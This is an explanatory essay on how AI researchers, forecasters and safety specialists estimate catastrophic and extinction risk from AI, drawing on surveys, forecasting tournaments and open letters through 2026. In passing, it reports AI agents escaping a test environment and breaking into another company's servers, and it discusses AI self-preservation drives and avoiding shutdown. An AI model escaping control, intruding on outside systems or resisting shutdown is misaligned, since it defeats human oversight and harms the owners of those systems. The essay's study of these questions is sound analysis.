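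But how much people worry about a harm depends on whether it is happening now and whether they might do something about it, so worry is not proportional to probability times harm. An American man of 60 has a more than 10 percent chance of dying within ten years, yet plenty of such men would name money or their children as their greatest worry. Misinformation is already here, and many AI researchers work on systems that could spread it or detect it.

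*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes the same gap between belief and concern among colleagues. Some say when asked that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet they "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". The essay also suggests why academics might avoid naming extinction. The field got a bad reputation for futuristic promises it could not keep, and after the "AI winters", when that reputation hurt the field, researchers learned to prefer rigorous results to talk about the future. Someone trained in that culture might be embarrassed to write "human extinction" in a survey box, but much less embarrassed to write "5" when asked for a percentage.

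The invented table shows only that the results are compatible. To learn whether real researchers resemble the people in its middle rows, someone would have to ask the same people both questions. The 2023 AI Impacts survey came close. The respondents who produced its 5 percent median also rated a list of harms, and 86 percent of those who rated the spread of false information thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. That is roughly what we would expect if many people gave extinction a modest probability and worried more about other things.

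The UCL team did find that worries varied with beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though the survey did not define the term. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the worry for about 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the worry for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

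So doubts about AGI explain part of the low figure, but not most of it. Even among researchers who were sure that AGI was coming, about 19 in 20 gave a different answer. They may have thought AGI was "inevitable" but a long way off. The results have probably aged in that respect. By November 2026, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, it had become very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers would confidently say AI couldn't do in the near future.

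### How fast, and who should answer for the results

Critics of the developers need evidence that researchers are worried and also want the companies to behave differently. On the second point, the UCL survey gives critics more support than its best-known figure suggests.

A survey reported by Tech Brew (2025) asked researchers whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". About four in ten disagreed, 29 percent agreed, and the rest took neither side.

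The result is harder to interpret than it looks because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position. A person can reject it while being content with the current pace, or while wanting companies to go a little slower than they could. The four in ten who rejected it therefore include both people who want a real slowdown and people who merely dislike haste. The 29 percent are more striking because they endorsed the extreme position.

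Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want fast development, but also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment. The ones who wanted speed were not necessarily the ones who worried. The heads of the AI companies express a similar combination of views, talking about both enormous danger and enormous benefit while they continue to build AI.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do. O'Donovan and colleagues had not expected so many to agree, since developers of a new technology often prefer to blame its users. Yet many respondents pointed to users in the open question. Researchers seem to think that most of the harm will come from other people's use of AI, but that its makers should still be held responsible.

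A majority also thought that the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities. This complaint about power is to be expected from a sample that mostly works in universities and competes with industry for staff and computing time. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

The researchers agreed more about how developers should use training data than about anything to do with extinction. Only one in four thought that AI companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65 percent wanted some constraint, either explicit permission from the creator or a way for creators to opt out. Industry researchers differed little from academics, with 43 percent and 47 percent respectively wanting explicit permission. By then, frontier developers had trained on vast amounts of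 public material, much of it without asking permission. Companies were doing something that most of the surveyed experts opposed, but the objection concerned the rights of authors and artists, so it cannot be treated as a warning about catastrophe.

Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the survey again left undefined. It usually means that anyone can download a model and change it. Openness could worsen the problem respondents most often worried about, since criminals can download models too, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copies. Supporters of openness reply that it lets outsiders find faults and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. Both arguments are serious, but researchers' opinions are hard to turn into a single instruction that a careful company could follow. If a developer kept its most dangerous model private,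 it would go against the majority in this survey, but many safety specialists would praise it.

### More safety research, but no halt

Many AI researchers wanted more work on safety before the current alarm about AI. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 524 respondents, 68 percent said the field should give AI safety more priority than it did then.

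AI Impacts found 49 percent for a similar question in 2016 and 70 percent in 2023. Most of the rise came by 2019, before the public had heard of chatbots that could write essays. The share then stayed near 70 percent while safety research grew a good deal. Each group compared what it wanted with the safety research of its own day, so the steady share means that researchers still wanted more after that growth.

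These surveys define "safety" broadly. The AI Impacts definition included research on long-term existential risks, as well as work on making models easier to interpret and on verifying that software does what it should. Someone who only wanted more reliable image classifiers could have answered yes. The figures are therefore good evidence that the profession thought safety was neglected, but weak evidence about which dangers it had in mind. They also don't show that respondents wanted capabilities research to slow down in the meantime.

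For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

The two shares add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently had to choose between the options. The 23 percent may well have wanted acceptable risks too, and the 77 percent may not have objected to AGI as a later goal. The result still puts most of these researchers at odds with the stated ambition of frontier developers, the companies that pursue AGI most directly. But a company could endorse the majority view by saying that its models already have an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, because the question didn't specify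 who decides what is acceptable. The same uncertainty about who decides makes it hard to say whether a developer responded adequately to a warning.

The same panel asked whether researchers should halt work aimed at AGI until there is a way to control such systems fully. About 70 percent opposed a halt, even though 77 percent wanted developers to put something else ahead of AGI. Quoting either figure alone gives a misleading impression of the group.

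Another of its results helps explain the reluctance to halt research. About 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and people who hold that view have little reason to stop research for fear of where it is leading. They answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so some might answer differently today.

### Researchers and the public

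On most measures, researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public is, the opposite of what one would expect if they were raising an alarm the public had yet to hear. The UCL team took several of its questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. In that survey, 28 percent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, about three times the share among researchers, and 36 percent thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers.

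When the public and the researchers chose from a list of possible harms, both had disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. The public's next concern was worse customer service, and the researchers' was people spending less time with one another. The comparison is loose because the researchers were surveyed worldwide and the public only in Britain, though O'Donovan and colleagues checked the British researchers and found no substantial differences. They take the overlap as a sign that researchers see AI much as other people do, as a "normal" technology with familiar kinds of harm.

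As in the AI Impacts survey, people are often both hopeful and worried about AI. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their pattern of answers. The largest group of scientists, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. Another 20.6 percent of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4 percent of the public. Skeptics made up 9.5 percent of scientists and 25.3 percent of the public.

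The study by Bao and colleagues helps interpret UCL's 87 percent. Researchers who think the benefits of AI exceed the risks may still think the risks are large, and the biggest group in the study held roughly that view. The study also suggests that knowing more about AI makes people less likely to be indifferent to it, although people who already expect great things of a technology are more likely to choose a career in it.

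Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar gap in optimism in the United States. Of the 1,013 experts surveyed, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But the two groups barely differed on regulation. Well over half of each worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far. This result is less favorable to developers than the optimism, because it means that people can expect good things from AI and still not trust the industry to manage it alone.

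### The November 2026 survey

All these surveys predate the events that made AI safety front-page news in 2026. The newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, could therefore be very important. In the November 7, 2026 report, Sandle wrote that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

If most surveyed researchers favored slowing down, that would be better evidence for the critics than any median probability, because it concerns what developers should do. But readers would also need to know whom the surveyors asked, who paid them and what wording they used, since each of these can change the result in surveys of AI researchers.

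In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The Decoder reported that 38.4 percent chose a faster pace, 34.7 percent a slower one, and 27 percent the current one. About three times as many people chose "much faster" as chose "much slower".

About a third of respondents supported slowing down in 2023 and more than half did three years later, but the two surveys asked different questions. The 2023 question covered AI progress in general, did not mention frontier models and offered no option to stop. Support may have grown after a year in which AI agents intruded on outside systems, but the figures are at least 15 points apart, and wording alone can produce a gap of that size.

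*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that the share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 percent. Each poll worded the question differently. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans also want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People can support both demands without having a view on how fast AI should develop.

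Combining those who would slow down with those who would stop is also a problem, because the two groups want very different things. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If researchers are similar, nearly all of the majority in Sandle's report could be people who want more time for testing, and the AAAI panel's finding that 70 percent opposed a halt would still hold. If they are not, the profession's view of a halt has changed since 2025.

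## Forecasting panels and surveys of safety specialists

Forecasting panels put new questions and some old ones to the same people over time. This makes them a more reliable way to track changes in opinion than the large surveys of AI researchers, which draw a new sample each time. Panel members usually have to write down their reasons, which makes them less likely to enter the first number that comes to mind, and some panels pay them for accuracy.

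Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when the question is about human extinction, because nobody can wait until 2100 to be paid, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to pay. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and colleagues work, has made the best-known attempts to get around this problem.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged groups debated the questions again, and their members resubmitted their answers. Participants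 could win prizes for well-argued reasons.

For questions that ran past 2030, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest scored best. This method rewards careful thought if careful people tend to arrive at similar answers, but it cannot penalize an error that everyone shares.

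The AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent, according to Hadshar's write-up with the institute. The organizers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12 percent and the superforecasters' was 2.13 percent. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

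Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' figure for human extinction from AI comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is half the rate of core damage that US nuclear regulators use as a benchmark for a single reactor, and extinction would be far worse than core damage. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to kill everyone. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

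Four months of argument barely changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome will be known in time to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

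The first observation also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should give a low risk estimate for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts also saw less risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by reciprocal score gave a median extinction probability of 0.24 percent, less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their higher scores may show only that they know each other's views.

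### Looking for the root of the disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues examined whether the two sides disagreed because they had not listened to each other. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical for an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

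The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The skeptics' arguments contributed little to the fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

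The two sides disagreed despite putting considerable effort into the project. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. They also gave similar odds that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group an 88 percent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas of thinking.

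The participants also searched for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned what would happen after 2030.

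The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the medians were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

The groups also reasoned from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. AI agents have since escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's servers, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

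The skeptics' figure of 0.12 percent gives companies less reason to dismiss warnings than it seems to, because many of the skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The two camps could agree that a developer ought to take precautions even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

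### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

If one side had predicted AI better so far, that would be a reason to trust it more about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. Across this result and three tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

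Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple extension of existing trends. The institute found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. The four AI results are also weak evidence for preferring the experts, because they all reflect the same few years of progress in similar systems.

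The superforecasters' mistake about speed could still have lowered their estimate of the risk. In a questionnaire after the tournament, they put extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, the same people's forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225 percent. The experts' estimate rose from 2 to 6 percent with the assumption. So faster progress would raise the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of four or more, but it would still be well below the experts'.

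People who worry a great deal about AI have also underestimated it. Epoch AI, a research group, assessed 421 forecasters' predictions for 2025. Most worked in or studied AI, usually with no more than five years' experience, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

The forecasters' median predictions for several technical tests were close to the actual results. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They overestimated public alarm by a factor of about three. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030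 did no better or worse than those who expected them later.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. It surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public roughly once a month. At the start, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia.

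In the first three rounds, the forecasts of economists and company engineers did not differ much as groups. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The questions in those rounds covered the progress and effects of AI but not catastrophe, so the professions might still differ on that risk.

In spring 2026 the panel again answered a first-round question about how important AI will be by 2040. The question's scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10.

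Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating of how much AI will matter rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered the same question, the increase reflects a real but modest change of opinion. A higher rating could reflect expected benefits or harms. In the same round, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

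The panel may still be too slow to adjust. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability would be one that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the round closed in May, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The next round, in May and June 2026, covered the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The estimate was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

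Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the danger, because it leaves society less time to adapt. This agreement supports critics who accuse the companies of racing. But the fivefold difference doesn't measure what a slowdown would achieve. The two scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030, and a slowdown might only delay the same capabilities.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

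The panel's next round of forecasts, which covered the benefits of AI, provides the strongest point for the companies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 in the rapid scenario and 1.65 million in the slow one. Someone who accepts all the panel's numbers has to weigh more than a million lives a year against an extra eight percentage points of catastrophic risk. The forecasts don't show how to make that trade-off, or whether a handful of companies should be making it.

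### People who work on existential risk

Some of the highest group estimates come from people whose job is to prevent catastrophe. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed attendees before the meeting. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

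The question didn't mention AI, although most respondents evidently had AI in mind. One thought most of the chance of full extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways, and one put extinction itself below 10 percent. For comparison, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates from the 2022 tournament for human extinction from all causes by 2100, which were 6 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters.

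A sample like this does not represent AI researchers in general, because the organizers invited people who had already chosen to work on existential risk. This selection can produce a high figure even if nobody changes their mind. In the earlier example of ten researchers with a median of 5 percent, the four highest answers were 10, 20, 35 and 80 percent. If only those four go on to work on existential risk and are invited to a summit, the summit's median will be 27.5 percent and its mean about 36 percent, even though the median for all ten is still 5 percent. The summit figures in this example are close to the real ones.

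A larger sample drawn the same way would have the same fault. The survey may not even represent safety specialists. One critic complained that the guest list favored a particular school of thought and that the reading material promoted that school's priorities. The organizers accepted that their sample was skewed toward people concerned about AI risk but thought the critic overstated the influence of the reading.

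None of this shows that the 59 respondents are wrong. They have probably thought about the question more than almost anyone, and their answers are good evidence of what people in their position believe. Forty-three wanted their community to put more effort into stopping people from using AI to seize power, while on average the 59 leaned slightly toward devoting fewer resources to the danger of AI itself taking over.

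### Does knowledge produce concern?

Safety specialists respond to the charge of selection bias by saying that other researchers are less worried because they don't know the arguments. To test this, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10 percent responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and roughly a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from a Cambridge fellowship program that Field took part in.

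Field found that opinions clustered into two views. One is that AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other is that AI is an uncontrollable agent, and that advanced systems will spontaneously develop a drive to preserve themselves.

The clusters are based on correlations between answers to these statements. These correlations don't show that researchers divide into two camps, because they would also appear if people were spread evenly between the two views. Many respondents were certainly in the middle, since 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements.

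Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence". This is the specialists' name for the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21 percent said they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (In his abstract, Field writes that just 21 percent "had heard of" it, but his detailed results show that the true share was higher.)

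Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

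Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That is possible, but his results fit at least two other explanations. People who are already worried may seek out the literature, while those who dismiss the first article they read never learn the terms. Or another trait, such as a taste for long theoretical arguments, may lead people both to read about AI safety and to be persuaded by it. The sample also includes safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about AI risk as part of their job. Even a few of them could produce much of a correlation this weak. And 51 percent of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, although most didn't know the technical term, so people can evidently reach the idea without reading the research.

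Field did try an experiment, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Respondents also read for only five minutes, which is too little time to learn a field.

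A longer talk seemed more persuasive at Harvard, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience. Of the 15 listeners who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

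This is the best evidence that hearing the arguments can cause concern, but it is not strong. The study had no comparison group, attendees may have felt they should agree with a speaker they had just heard, and Soares co-wrote the study. Before the talk, attendees who knew more about the subject were no more worried than those who knew less. We would not expect that if knowledge reliably produced concern, although a link could exist among researchers in general and not show up here because everyone had chosen to attend.

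The eight-week project with the 11 skeptics is harder to reconcile with the idea. They read and argued for a median of 80 hours and could state the other side's case well, but they moved by 0.02 percentage points. They may have been unusually hard to persuade, because the organizers chose them for being skeptical. Still, they show that a person can know the arguments and reject them, so a company's critics can't assume that every unworried researcher is uninformed.

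A better experiment would recruit machine-learning researchers who know little about AI safety and randomly assign them to one of two courses lasting several weeks. One would cover the main safety arguments and the best objections to them, and the other would cover an unrelated subject. Participants would estimate the risk before the course, just after it and a year later, and the analysis would include those who dropped out. The experiment would need around 70 people per course to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about as large as Field's correlation suggests.

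If the first group became more worried and stayed that way, that would show that knowledge produces concern. To test the opposite explanation, that concern leads people to learn more, someone would have to follow a few hundred other researchers for several years without teaching them anything, and see whether those who worried at the start went on to read more. Both explanations could be true. If a course does make people more worried, that may show only that its arguments are persuasive, not that they are correct.

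### The estimates by group

The table gives medians for the groups in this section, with one AI Impacts result for comparison. The questions differ in the event they describe, the deadline and the assumed cause.

| Group | Date | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, persuasion tournament | October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, persuasion tournament | October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
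| AI experts, persuasion tournament | October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, persuasion tournament | October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Concerned group, follow-up project | May 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical group, follow-up project | May 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
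| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Summit on Existential Security attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Experts, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Experts, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | June 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

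Groups can be compared directly only in rows that share both a question and a date. The difference between the 12 percent in 2022 and the 2 and 10 percent in 2026, for instance, does not establish that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure comes from about 30 AI specialists who made no assumption about the speed of progress, and the 2026 figures come from a panel in which economists and policy specialists outnumber computer scientists.

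## Open letters and signed statements

Open letters are the best-known expert warnings about AI. Unlike a survey, an open letter records only people who agree with enough of its text to sign it. Since 2015, signatories have asked first for more research, then for a pause, then for a prohibition, and most recently for tools that would let rival companies slow down together. Leaders of the frontier developers signed some of these statements, while campaigners aimed others at them.

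### From research to principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories recommended more research on the benefits and safety of AI and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter was barely a warning, since it mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction and didn't ask anyone to slow down.

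Almost everyone in the field could agree to that. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research center on existential risk, lists all three founders of DeepMind among the first to sign. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, also signed, as did Bengio, Musk, the head of Nvidia, and Dietterich, who later declined to take the AI Impacts survey. So did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became a prominent critic of the idea that AI threatens humanity. Because the letter suited both sides of that dispute, we can learn little from its signatures about how many people are on each side.

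Two years later the institute brought researchers from universities and companies to a conference at Asilomar, California, where they settled on 23 principles. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organizers surveyed everyone there and kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) says that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", that existential risks call for efforts in proportion to their expected impact, and that AI designed to improve itself recursively needs "strict safety and control measures".

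These principles are closer to rules of conduct than anything in the 2015 letter, but they contain no deadlines or tests. People could also sign them without sharing the worry behind them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on future AI, but said the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He said he was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.

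### The six-month pause

The next major letter was the first to ask developers to halt work. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that covered all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies could not arrange it quickly. In answers to common questions, the institute stressed that it was not asking for a ban on AI research and that the request affected only "a very small pool of actors".

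The signatories also quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the first 1,100 signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

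The pause did not happen. No government imposed a moratorium, and Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most standard tests. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

This is the clearest case of experts asking developers for something specific and developers not doing it. The companies certainly knew about the request, but critics cannot show that AI researchers as a body supported it. When AI Impacts asked researchers later that year what pace of progress would be best, slightly more chose a faster pace than a slower one.

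### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked some of the letter's earliest signatories why they signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right step. Most did not expect the kind of apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

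The signatories all believed that companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped to give developers an excuse for caution in front of their competitors, while others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, unemployment, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and loss of control over AI. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter had probably slowed the companies somewhat, though he admitted this was impossible to know.

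Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and acknowledge its small sample and selection bias, so it cannot show how common these views were among all the signatories. But a few such cases are enough to show that someone can sign a long letter without accepting its reasons. Critics therefore cannot count every signatory as a person who expects catastrophe. Signatories with ordinary worries also wanted developers to slow down, so developers cannot dismiss the letter as the work of people frightened by science fiction.

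### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence short enough to leave little to disagree with. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of the statement's release.

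This time the developers' leaders signed too, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, alongside Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Meta's leaders did not, as the organizers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Musk was also missing at first, according to the technology blog Pixel Envy's post *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’*, though two co-founders of xAI are on the list.

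The sentence contains no probability, no date and no request to any company. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50 percent. The Center for AI Safety claimed more in its press release. It described the coalition as "establishing" that extinction from AI is among the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish how serious a problem is.

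Open letters and signed statements can establish what the signatories had heard and were willing to endorse. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the warning published on May 30, 2023, so they could not claim afterward that nobody had warned them.

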